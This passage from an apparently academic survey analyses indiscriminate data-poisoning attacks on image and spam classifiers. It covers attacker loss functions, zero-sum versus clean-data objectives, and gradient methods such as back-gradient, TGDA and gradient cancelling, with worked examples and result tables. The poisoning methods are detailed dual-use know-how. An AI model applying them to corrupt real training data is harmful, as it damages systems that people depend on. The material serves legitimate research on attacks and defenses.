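The difference in strength is a practical problem for attacks that try to reproduce the gradient of a reversed loss. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that this gradient may differ in scale from the gradient of the victim's loss. The attacker can then usually hope to match only its direction, which does not guarantee the intended damage. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ roughly indicates the size of the mismatch. At $p = 0.99$, the reverse cross-entropy gradient on a clean example is 99 times as long as the cross-entropy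 gradient on the same example.

### Ten test points

Two hypothetical models show how far a loss can depart from accuracy. Both are tested on the same ten points in a two-class problem, where a model is wrong whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

Model A has a cross-entropy of 0.05 on nine points ($p \approx 0.951$) and 20 on the tenth ($p$ is about two in a billion), and its accuracy is 90%. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on all ten points and narrowly misclassifies each one, so its accuracy is 0%.

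The mean cross-entropy is $(9 \times 0.05 + 20)/10 = 2.045$ for model A and $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$ for model B. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose model A, which makes one mistake, over model B, which makes ten. With reverse cross-entropy, each of model A's nine correct points contributes $-\log(1 - 0.951) \approx 3.02$ and the wrong point contributes almost nothing, so the mean is about 2.72. Model B's mean is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$. The attacker minimises this loss and so chooses model B.

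| Attacker's objective | Model A (90% accuracy) | Model B (0% accuracy) | Preferred model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Maximise cross-entropy | 2.045 | 0.916 | A |
| Maximise hinge loss | 2.10 | 1.41 | A |
| Maximise cross-entropy capped at 9 | 0.945 | 0.916 | A |
| Maximise cross-entropy capped at 1.61 | 0.206 | 0.916 | B |
| Maximise Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.085 | 0.274 | B |
| Minimise reverse cross-entropy | 2.72 | 0.51 | B |

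Capping the loss on each point helps only if the cap is low enough. With a cap of 9, one badly misclassified point still adds slightly more to the total loss than ten narrowly misclassified points combined, although its share of the total would be much smaller in a set of thousands.

An attacker who minimizes reverse cross-entropy may also choose a change that causes no new mistakes over one that causes many. Lowering $p$ from 0.9999 to 0.9 on one point reduces the total loss by 6.9 but doesn't change the model's prediction. Lowering $p$ from 0.6 to 0.4 on each of ten points causes ten new mistakes but reduces the total by only 4.1.

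These numbers are made up to show that a mismatch is possible, not as evidence that real poisoning attacks produce models like A. Mummadi and colleagues describe the same problem for universal perturbations, where one pattern has to fool the model on many images and the best change to the pattern differs between images. They attribute a "winner-takes-all tendency" to cross-entropy having no upper bound, with the model making very confident mistakes on some images and classifying others correctly. Shafahi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a perturbation that fools the model on one image could send the average loss to infinity.

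### How retraining limits the loss

A poisoning attacker can't choose between models A and B directly. The victim chooses the weights by minimising cross-entropy on a training set that is still mostly clean, which may keep the damage from concentrating on a few points. If the model is confidently wrong on a clean training point, the gradient of the victim's loss pushes the correct logit up with magnitude $1-p$. The attacker's cross-entropy pushes the correct logit down with the same magnitude on a validation point with the same $p$. So where validation points resemble clean training points, the victim's training opposes the attacker most strongly on the points where the attacker's gradient is largest.

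The victim's training also limits the total. A victim can always fall back on a model that gives all $K$ classes equal probability, which has a loss of $\log K$ on every point, clean or poisoned. If training finds the true minimum, the result must be at least as good as this fallback. Since the loss on the poison can't be negative, adding a poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$ leaves

$$\text{mean loss on clean training data} \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\log K$$

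With two classes and $\varepsilon = 3\%$, the limit is 0.71. Model A's average of 2.045 and model B's average of 0.916 are both too high to occur on the clean training data.

But the limit applies only to the total. Ten training points could have a total loss of up to 7.1, which is enough for one point to have a loss of about 7 or for all ten to be barely misclassified. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy counts these two outcomes as almost equally good, even though the second has ten times as many mistakes.

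The limit also doesn't cover points outside the training set, and deep networks can fit their training data perfectly while failing elsewhere. Huang, Emam and colleagues demonstrated this by optimising a network's weights directly, using cross-entropy on the training images and reverse cross-entropy on other images of the same kind. On photographs of house numbers, ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy with both ordinary and modified training, but its test accuracy was 97.1% with the former and 28.2% with the latter.

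This experiment changed the victim's loss, which a data-poisoning attacker can't do, so it shows only that such weights exist. Ordinary training doesn't seem to reach them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to volume, the size of the region around a minimum where training loss stays low. Minima that generalize well have much larger regions, so training is more likely to end up in one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the experiments to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding mislabelled images to the training data. The resulting minima also fitted the clean training data but had noticeably smaller volumes, even when the added images equalled only about 3% of the original set.

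Retraining and a small budget therefore make a model like A less likely, and the damage from maximising cross-entropy may be fairly well spread. But neither changes how the loss weights different points. In the earlier example with 100 validation points, no point had an extreme loss, yet most of the weight went to the five that the model already got wrong.

### Down to chance or below it

A model that has learned nothing about its inputs is right about half the time on two equally common classes and about a tenth of the time on ten. An attacker can lower accuracy to this level by destroying what the model has learned. For accuracy to fall below this level, the model must have learned something about the right answer and be using it to avoid that answer. For example, reversing the answers of a two-class model with 0% accuracy would produce a perfect classifier.

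The losses differ in how much they reward this further step. When a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the gradient magnitude on the correct logit is still 0.9 for maximised cross-entropy, but only 0.1 for reverse cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy falls from 4.61 at $p = 0.99$ to about 0.11 at chance, so an attacker who brings a point down that far has already made 98% of the possible reduction. With two classes, reverse cross-entropy is still 0.69 at chance ($p = 0.5$), so much more of the reduction lies below chance, and the gradient magnitude there is 0.5.

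Poisoning can push accuracy below chance in very simple problems. In 2023, Lu and colleagues trained logistic regression on a toy dataset built from four points in the plane, each repeated 50 times with a little noise. Accuracy fell from 100% on the clean model to 0% with enough added poison. Their attack aimed at a chosen set of bad weights, so the result shows that poisoning can cause this drop but doesn't show which loss would produce it.

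Deep networks poisoned under small budgets stay far above chance accuracy. Even TGDA, from the 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues, left ResNet-18 with about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. At that level, an attack's success depends on how well its loss turns correct answers into wrong ones, and the loss's behaviour below chance has little effect.

### Experiments that change only the loss

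To measure the effect of the loss, an experimenter would change only the loss function and keep the solver, victim, budget and validation data fixed. The step size would need separate tuning for each loss because the gradients differ so much in magnitude. None of the papers examined reports such an experiment for an indiscriminate attack that adds or replaces part of the training data, though one may exist elsewhere.

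In the 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues attribute TGDA's performance partly to "choosing an appropriate loss function for the attacker". But the main experiments that vary the objective change the data on which the attacker measures the loss, not the loss function. Other experiments vary who moves first, the number of optimisation steps and how the network that generates the poison is prepared.

The closest comparison is between TGDA and gradient matching, in the 2023 paper. TGDA maximises the loss on validation data. Gradient matching uses reverse cross-entropy and looks for poison whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of that loss. Both attacks add the poison to the clean data.

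| Poisoning fraction | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: gradient matching | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: TGDA | TinyImageNet, ResNet-34: gradient matching | TinyImageNet, ResNet-34: TGDA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 6.01 | 5.54 | 5.53 | 4.42 |
| 10% | 7.62 | 6.28 | 7.72 | 6.52 |
| 100% | 9.80 | 17.21 | 10.85 | 14.33 |

The figures are accuracy drops in percentage points. Gradient matching did slightly more damage than TGDA at the two smaller budgets and much less at the largest. The loss alone can't explain these differences, because gradient matching works from a fixed model trained on clean data, while TGDA accounts for the victim's retraining.

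The literature on targeted poisoning is of little help either. Huang and colleagues ran separate tests of MetaPoison's optimisation steps, perturbation sizes, target images and number of models, but not of its loss. They used a margin loss when they wanted a chosen wrong class and reverse cross-entropy when any wrong class would do, so the goal changed along with the loss. A targeted test would in any case reveal little about the choice between cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy, because with one target image and one model the two gradients point the same way, and many optimisers largely cancel out differences in their length.

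Better evidence comes from universal perturbations, which are attacks on trained models in which one change has to cause many errors. Shafahi and colleagues attacked Inception-V3, an image classifier, on ImageNet and varied only the cap on cross-entropy. They repeated each setting with five random subsets of the training data and measured accuracy on the whole validation set. The attack was more successful with a cap of 9 than with no cap, as expected from the argument about runaway losses.

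The same paper shows how much the optimiser can matter when the loss is held fixed. On CIFAR-10, the researchers attacked a network with 95.2% accuracy by raising cross-entropy with four different optimisers. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.56%, while the other three reduced it to between 13% and 14%, about 29 percentage points lower.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) compared several losses for universal perturbations that push every image towards one chosen class. A loss that caps the logits' contribution generally worked best. Perturbations trained with cross-entropy fooled the models less often, which the paper attributes to cross-entropy using the logits of all classes. Later work has not settled on one loss. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023)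 used both a capped cross-entropy and a loss on the logits in its experiments.

An attack on a segmentation model has to change the predicted class of 100,000 or more pixels by altering one image. *TsallisPGD* (2026) argues that pixels the model already gets wrong can dominate the average cross-entropy, so an attack may raise the loss without causing many more errors. As remedies, Croce and colleagues tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence and masked cross-entropy, which ignores every pixel the model currently gets wrong. An ignored pixel can return to the correct class while the attack works on others, so *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) ignores a wrong pixel only once the model is at least 75% confident in its mistake.

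The table gives the percentage of pixels that two models still classified correctly under attack. One was trained normally, and the other was trained to resist such attacks. SegPGD is an earlier attack that also modifies the usual loss.

| Model and perturbation bound (0–255 scale) | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 43.0 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
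| Ordinary, 1 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Resistant, 4 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Resistant, 8 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Resistant, 12 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 31.5 |

Croce and colleagues also improved the optimiser, so the loss may not account for the whole gap between SegPGD and the newer attacks. The gap depends heavily on the attack's strength. When the resistant model still classified about three quarters or more of the pixels correctly, all three losses gave nearly the same result. The results differed clearly only once the attacks could flip more than half the pixels.

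Indiscriminate poisoning with a 3% budget is closer to the weak attacks, since the victim still gets most inputs right. If the same pattern holds for poisoning, changing the loss would make little difference at small budgets and more at large ones. The comparison is loose, however, because a finished model does not change in response to an attack, while a model being poisoned keeps correcting its mistakes on clean data as it trains. This could shrink the advantage of a bounded loss even at large budgets.

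## Measuring the loss on clean data or on the victim's training data

An attacker who has settled on a loss function still has to choose the data to measure it on. The outer objective used so far is $\mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)$, the loss on clean validation data. The main alternative is the victim's own training loss:

$$\max_{D_p} \, \min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w)$$

When the attacker measures the loss on the victim's training data, the attacker chooses the poison to raise that loss and the victim chooses the weights to lower it. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The clean-data problem isn't zero-sum, because the attacker and the victim measure their losses on different data.

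### Why attackers use the victim's loss

The zero-sum objective is much easier to optimise. Suppose the attacker adjusts the features $x$ of one poisoned point, and let $F$ be the outer objective. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \nabla_x F + \left(\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w F$$

The first term is the direct effect of moving the point with the weights fixed, and the second is the indirect effect through the victim's retraining. If $F$ is the victim's training loss, then $\nabla_w F$ is zero at $w_*$ because training has reached a minimum. The indirect term is therefore zero, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the weights respond to the poison.

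With the clean-data objective, the direct term disappears, leaving only the indirect term, which is hard to compute. Lu and colleagues point out that simple gradient methods omit the indirect term, so they get a gradient of zero.

Ease of computation doesn't show that the victim's loss is a good substitute for clean loss. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, give an argument for the substitution. They consider a victim who deletes outliers and then trains on the remaining data, and they want to limit the loss that any attacker could cause on new inputs. Their argument has three premises:

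1. The loss on new inputs is close to the loss on the clean training data. This is reasonable if the training set is large and a penalty on the weights prevents overfitting.
2. The loss on any point is at least zero, so adding the poisoned points' loss can only raise the total. The combined loss is therefore an upper bound on the clean loss.
3. Deleting outliers removes few important clean points, so the victim trains on roughly all the clean data.

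With $\mathcal{L}$ as an average over points, the second premise is

$$\mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, w) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, w) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(D_p, w) \;=\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$$

An upper bound on the clean loss is useful to a defender, because if the largest possible combined loss is low, the clean loss must be low under every attack. The bound is less useful to an attacker, because raising it doesn't necessarily raise the clean loss. The combined loss is close to the clean loss only if the victim's model has a low loss on the poisoned points.

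*Exchanging the maximum and the minimum.* The zero-sum problem is even easier if the loss is convex in the weights. Convexity means that the loss at the average of two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their two losses. Support vector machines and logistic regression have convex losses, but deep networks don't.

A small game shows why convexity matters. Poison $a$ has a loss of 0 under model 1 and 1 under model 2, and poison $b$ has the reverse. If the attacker commits to one poison first, the victim picks the model that fits it, and the loss is 0. If the victim commits to a model first, the attacker picks the poison that the model fits badly, and the loss is 1. Now suppose the attacker can use half of each poison and the victim can average the two models. The mixed poison has a loss of 0.5 under either model. If the loss is convex, the averaged model has a loss of at most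 0.5 on either poison. Both orders then give 0.5, so the attacker can solve the problem in whichever order is easier.

The easier order puts the victim first:

$$\min_{w} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)} \ell(w; x, y) \Big]$$

Here $\ell(w; x, y)$ is the loss on a single point, and the maximum is over all points that would pass the victim's outlier filter. For fixed weights, the worst poison is many copies of the one allowed point with the highest loss. The resulting "min-max" attack finds that point, adds it to the poison, takes one training step on the clean data and the new point, and repeats until the budget runs out. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the combined loss, which the attack nearly reaches when the loss is convex and the dataset is large.

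Steinhardt and colleagues tested the attack on linear support vector machines. Adding 3% poison raised the test error on a set of film reviews from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centre of each class. On two image datasets, the error was at most 4% even with 30% poison. But when the victim estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on one of these datasets, handwritten 1s and 7s, from 1% to 40%.

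The min-max attack also caused a higher test loss than an attack that followed the gradient of the test loss itself. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the gradient attack got stuck in local optima. The zero-sum objective was a less accurate measure of damage, but the attacker could optimize it well, which mattered more on these data. It also helped that the combined loss stayed close to the clean loss, because the victim's model fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small budgets.

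### Poison that the victim cannot fit

The zero-sum objective is convenient because it gives the attacker a direct gradient, that of the loss on the poisoned point itself. An attacker who follows this gradient moves each poisoned point to wherever the current model fits it worst. This harms the victim only if the model then changes to fit the point. When there are few poisoned points, the victim may get a lower total loss by not fitting them.

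Suppose a victim has 100 clean points in two classes and can choose between two models. The good model classifies every clean point correctly, with a loss of 0.02 on each. The bad model has the same loss on 95 of them but misclassifies the other five, with a loss of 1 on each. The attacker can add one of two sets of three poisoned points:

- *Contradictory poison* consists of copies of clean points that both models get right, but with the wrong labels. Each copy has a loss of 3.92 under either model.
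- *Persuasive poison* consists of points that the good model fits badly, with a loss of 3 each, and the bad model fits well, with a loss of 0.1 each.

| Poison | Total training loss, good model | Total training loss, bad model | Victim's choice | Clean loss | Clean mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Contradictory | 13.8 | 18.7 | Good | 2.0 | 0 |
| Persuasive | 11.0 | 7.2 | Bad | 6.9 | 5 |

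After the victim has chosen, the training loss is 13.8 with the contradictory poison and 7.2 with the persuasive poison, so a zero-sum attacker prefers the contradictory poison, which causes no mistakes. The clean loss is 2.0 with the contradictory poison and 6.9 with the persuasive poison. An attacker who measures clean loss therefore prefers the persuasive poison, which causes five mistakes.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) identify this weakness in the min-max attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They attacked a linear support vector machine that filtered spam from Enron emails, using 3% added poison. The clean model had an error of about 3%. The min-max attack raised the error to only 10.0% against a victim who deleted the training points with the highest loss. When they also required the poison to have a low loss under a set of bad weights chosen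 in advance, the error rose to 23.7%.

The gap between 10.0% and 23.7% overstates how weak the objective itself is, because the victim's filter removes the kind of poison that the min-max attack tends to produce. Some of that poison may have had little effect because the victim never trained on it.

The losses of deep networks aren't convex, so exchanging the maximum and minimum can change the answer. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bounds fail for such losses, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general method for certifying ordinary training against many kinds of poisoning.

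The first premise is also weaker for deep networks, since a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. The zero-sum objective does not measure this damage. If a network is flexible enough to fit every clean and poisoned point, its training loss ends up near zero whether the poison is harmful or harmless, so the objective is nearly the same for both. The main exceptions are points that no network could fit, such as identical images with different labels, which make up the contradictory poison in the example.

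All of this depends on the victim having clean data to fit instead of the poison. When the attacker alters every training example, the victim has no clean data, and the zero-sum objective can work well.

### Following the gradient through training

An attacker who keeps the clean-data objective must compute $\partial w_*/\partial x$, which describes how the trained weights change as a poisoned point moves. Let $f$ be the victim's training loss, and let $\ell$ now be the loss on the validation data. Researchers have developed three main ways to compute this derivative.

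*Implicit differentiation.* At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero: $\nabla_w f(x, w_*) = 0$. If $x$ moves slightly, $w_*$ has to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla_{wx} f + \nabla_{ww} f \, \frac{\partial w_*}{\partial x} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial w_*}{\partial x} = -(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} \, \nabla_{wx} f$$

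The Hessian $\nabla_{ww} f$ describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and $\nabla_{wx} f$ describes how the gradient changes when the poisoned point moves. A poisoned point shifts the weights most when it changes the gradient a lot in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

As a simple check of the formula, suppose the victim has 99 clean numbers and one poisoned number $x$, and picks the $w$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - x_i)^2$ over all 100. The solution $w_*$ is their mean, so raising $x$ by 1 raises $w_*$ by 0.01. The formula gives the same result, since the Hessian is 1 and $\nabla_{wx} f$ is −1/100, which makes $\partial w_*/\partial x = 0.01$.

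Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated the attack's gradient from the properties of the SVM's optimal solution. In that solution, the training points fall into three groups: points on the margin around the decision boundary, points that violate the margin, and "reserve" points, which lie outside the margin on the correct side. Moving a reserve point slightly does not change the boundary.

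*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the procedure. The attacker copies a training point, flips its label and moves it a small, fixed distance along the gradient of the validation error. The attacker then updates the machine's solution and moves the point again, repeating this until the error stops changing much. The gradient formula assumes that no point switches groups during a step, so the steps are small. A copy that starts too close to the boundary may become a reserve point, which stalls the attack.

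According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. Lu and colleagues list the training set for this attack as 100 images, so one point was a 1% poisoning budget.

Implicit differentiation needs a loss with some curvature, but the hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Koh and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of the hinge loss in their own gradient attack on the Enron filter. This attack, which used the clean-data objective, raised the error to 18.3% but took 286 minutes to reach 17%. The zero-sum attack with the extra requirement on the poison passed 17% in 28 minutes.

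The cost grows quickly with the size of the model. A network with 450,000 weights has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. The attacker can avoid writing it down by solving $\nabla_{ww} f \, v = \nabla_w \ell$ for the vector $v$ with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of the Hessian and a series of vectors. Comparing two gradients gives each product:

$$\nabla_{ww} f \, z \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_w f(w + hz) - \nabla_w f(w)}{h}$$

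Here $z$ is the vector and $h$ is a small number. The formula for $\partial w_*/\partial x$ still assumes that the victim has trained to an accurate minimum. For a deep network, the attacker would take too long to repeat that training after every change to the poison.

*Back-gradient optimisation.* Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this by treating training as a fixed number of gradient steps, $T$, and differentiating through the steps themselves. The attacker trains the model for $T$ steps and then works backwards from the last to the first. The calculation keeps two running quantities. One, $a$, is the gradient of the final validation loss with respect to the weights at the current point in training, and starts as $\nabla_w \ell$ at the final weights. The other, $b$, collects the effect of the poisoned point and starts at zero. For each training step, the attacker updates

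$$b \leftarrow b - \eta \, \nabla_{xw} f \; a, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta \, \nabla_{ww} f \; a$$

where $\eta$ is the victim's learning rate. At the end, $b$ is the gradient the attacker needs. The calculation uses the weights from every step of training, and storing all of them would take too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues recover them as they go by running gradient descent in reverse.

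In the example of the mean, a victim with a learning rate of 0.1 has a sensitivity of $0.01 \times (1 - 0.9^T)$ after $T$ steps. Ten steps give 65% of the exact value and 60 steps give 99.8%. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 60 steps for handwritten digits and 80 to 200 for spam and malware. Real models can need far more steps than this one-weight example, because their loss is nearly flat in some directions and training moves slowly along them.

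With a training set of 1,000 digits, the method almost doubled the error of logistic regression using less than 6% poison. It also raised the error of a small neural network for spam filtering to as much as 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of a very small training set. A convolutional network with over 450,000 weights was much harder to damage. Ten poisoned points in a set of 1,000 images had no significant effect on it, while in the same setting the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%.

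*Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA).* Lu and colleagues alternate between improving the poison and training the victim, so the attacker never has to wait for training to finish. The victim takes ordinary gradient steps. The attacker follows the total derivative of the validation loss:

$$D_x \ell \;=\; \nabla_x \ell \;-\; \nabla_{xw} f \, (\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} \, \nabla_w \ell$$

The first term is again zero. The second is the one from implicit differentiation, which Lu and colleagues also compute with conjugate gradients. They describe TGDA as the limit of differentiating through more and more training steps. In the example of the mean, this corresponds to $1 - 0.9^T$ approaching 1.

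The formula is exact only at a minimum where the Hessian is invertible, but TGDA applies it while the weights are still changing. Lu and colleagues note that influence functions, an older method that uses the same inverse, have proved inaccurate for neural networks. The total derivative is therefore best treated as an approximation, and its usefulness for deep networks depends on how well the attack works in practice.

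TGDA generates its poisoned images with a neural network. The attacker adjusts that network's weights instead of the individual images, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned points.

### The TGDA experiments of 2022

While building the attack, Lu and colleagues trained on 70% of the clean training data and validated on the other 30%. They first trained the generating network to reproduce clean images, then alternated one attacker step with 20 victim steps. The poison amounted to 3% of the clean training data. To measure the damage, they discarded the victim's weights, trained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, and compared its test accuracy with that of a model trained the same way on clean data alone.

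The table shows the accuracy drops on MNIST in percentage points. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Attack | Outer objective | Logistic regression | Dense network | CNN |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flipped labels | None | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | Victim's training loss | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Back-gradient | Clean validation loss | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA | Clean validation loss | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
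| TGDA study's zero-sum version | Victim's training loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |

Flipping labels barely affected the three-layer dense network or the small convolutional network (CNN). Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for the dense network and 0.07 for the CNN. They replaced each label $y$ with $10 - y$, which leaves every 5 correctly labelled and so slightly weakens this baseline.

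On both neural networks, the clean-data objective worked better than the zero-sum objective, as expected from the argument about poison that the victim can't fit. Under the zero-sum attack, the CNN's accuracy even rose from 99.13% to 99.55%, which cut its mistakes on the 10,000 test images from 87 to 45. If the poisoned images kept their correct labels, as TGDA's do, they may have served as extra training examples of difficult digits. Lu and colleagues report the spread over repeated runs only for TGDA, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was chance.

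The min-max attack and the zero-sum version have identical results, to two decimal places, on the dense network and the CNN. The two rows may come from the same runs, so counting them as independent evidence would be unwise.

On logistic regression, min-max lowered accuracy by 2.55 points, almost as much as TGDA, while the zero-sum version lowered it by only 0.02. Both attacks use the zero-sum objective, so the objective can't explain this difference. Min-max was designed for convex models like this one, and it can choose wrong labels for its poison. These results show only that the zero-sum version did badly, not that the zero-sum objective is a bad choice for logistic regression.

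Lu and colleagues also changed other parts of TGDA while keeping the clean-data objective. These tests help show how large the objective's effect is compared with the effects of those other changes.

| Change to TGDA | Logistic regression | Dense network | CNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Zero-sum objective | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Generating network not trained beforehand | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
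| Victim moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Victim restarts from clean weights each round | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| No victim steps during the attack | 0.05 | 0.02 | not tested |
| 20 attacker steps for each victim step | 3.06 | 1.71 | not tested |

Changing the objective had the largest effect on every model, but the way the attacker optimised it also had a large effect. When the generating network wasn't trained beforehand, the attack lost over 60% of its effect on the dense network and the CNN, and about 90% on logistic regression. It hardly worked when the simulated victim didn't retrain during the attack. Taking 20 attacker steps for each victim step required about ten times as much computation as the standard setting but did more damage, so the standard version of TGDA hadn't found the best poison for its own objective.

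Lu and colleagues credit the attack's success to both its loss function and "algorithms that exploit second-order information", meaning the Hessian. The tests don't separate the two, because switching to the zero-sum objective also removes most of the effect of second-order information. The term that contains the Hessian is multiplied by $\nabla_w f$, which is close to zero once the victim has trained.

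To isolate the effect of second-order information, an experiment would keep the clean-data objective and replace the Hessian term with an approximation that takes less compute, such as differentiating through a few training steps. The attacker can't just delete the term, because the remaining gradient is zero. Back-gradient optimisation and the adapted version of MetaPoison both use the clean-data objective with such approximations, and both did less damage than TGDA. But they also construct the poison differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Hessian contributed.

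TGDA's accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 were larger, at 4.29 points for a small CNN and 5.54 for ResNet-18. Attacking ResNet-18 directly would have taken too much computation, so Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran TGDA on each, which took 162 hours on eight processors. For added poison, they compared the clean-data and zero-sum objectives only on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show how much of the damage depends on measuring the loss on clean data.

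## Aiming at bad parameters or a harmful gradient instead of a loss

An attacker who maximises clean loss has to find damaging weights and the data that produces them at the same time. The attacker can instead first find weights that perform badly, without considering how training could produce them, and then look for data that makes training converge to them. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) calls this two-step approach a model-targeted attack and the direct approach objective-driven. The weights the attacker aims for are the target parameters. A model-targeted attack can still be indiscriminate, as long as the target parameters cause mistakes across ordinary inputs.

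### Fixing the weights first

The attack that raised the Enron spam filter's error to 23.7% used target parameters as an extra requirement on the poison. Koh and colleagues also built an attack, the "KKT attack", entirely around these parameters. Because the weights are fixed in advance, the attacker does not have to work out how the trained weights depend on the poison, which is the hard part of the two-level problem. The attacker only has to find poison for which the fixed weights satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for a minimum of the victim's training loss. For a smooth loss with no limits on the weights, these conditions require only that the gradient is zero.

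Koh and colleagues proved that if any set of poisoned points makes a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression learn the target parameters, then copies of two distinct points, one per class, can do the same without a larger budget. The proof assumes that the points allowed in each class form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two allowed points is also allowed. The attacker can therefore search for two points instead of thousands. Filters that flag isolated points also miss these copies, because the copies are clustered together.

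Suya and colleagues add points one at a time. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison collected so far, then adds the point with the largest value of

$$\ell(w_t; x, y) - \ell(\hat{w}; x, y)$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\hat{w}$ is the target. The attacker then retrains and repeats. This rule avoids the main weakness of the min-max attack, which picks points by their loss under the current model alone. In the earlier example with 100 clean points, the difference is zero for the contradictory poison and 2.9 for the persuasive poison, so the attacker would choose the persuasive poison.

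If the loss is convex and the victim uses a suitable penalty on the weights, the model trained on this poison approaches the target as the number of points grows. The guaranteed distance depends on how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does, so a worse target needs more points to guarantee the same distance. In experiments, the method brought the trained model closer to every target than the KKT attack did with the same number of points, but the two methods had about the same success rate in indiscriminate attacks.

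### Cancelling the gradient

Retraining after every new point would take too long for a deep network. In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues instead optimise all the poisoned points together, with an attack they call gradient cancelling. Let $g(D)$ be the average gradient of the victim's loss on data $D$, computed at the target parameters $\hat{w}$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{D_p} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert g(D_{tr}) + \varepsilon \, g(D_p) \rVert^2$$

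The first term is the gradient of the loss on the clean data at $\hat{w}$, and the second is the gradient on the poison there, scaled by the poisoning fraction. If they sum to zero, gradient descent does not move a victim's weights from $\hat{w}$.

Suppose a victim averages 99 clean numbers with mean 0 and one poisoned number $x$, and the attacker wants the result to be 1. With the squared loss used earlier, the average clean gradient at $w = 1$ is 1, and the poisoned number adds $(1 - x)/99$. These cancel when $x = 100$. With two poisoned numbers, each would only need to be 50.5.

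For images, the attacker starts from a random sample of clean training images and computes the clean gradient once. At each step, the attacker computes the poison's gradient, adds it to the clean gradient, and adjusts the pixels, but not the labels, to shrink the sum. Because $\hat{w}$ never changes, the attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training or invert a Hessian, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation.

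Like gradient cancelling, gradient matching compares gradients at fixed weights, but it uses the clean model's weights, so it controls the direction in which the poison first pushes the victim but not where training stops. On a small regression problem, Lu and colleagues found that gradient cancelling reached the same target at every budget they tried, but gradient matching led to different weights at each budget.

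### The loss used to find the target

The second step doesn't measure damage. It works equally well for good and bad weights, so the harm depends on how the attacker chose the target. Lu and colleagues (2022) saw this as an obstacle to attacking deep networks, because earlier attackers had usually found targets by training on many mislabelled points, and that method worked poorly on deep networks.

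The 2023 paper instead takes its targets from a method that changes a trained model's weights directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, developed it to measure how fragile networks are. Starting from trained weights $w$, they look for the change $a$ that raises the loss most within a fixed size limit:

$$\max_{\lVert a \rVert = r} \; \mathcal{L}(D, w + a) - \mathcal{L}(D, w)$$

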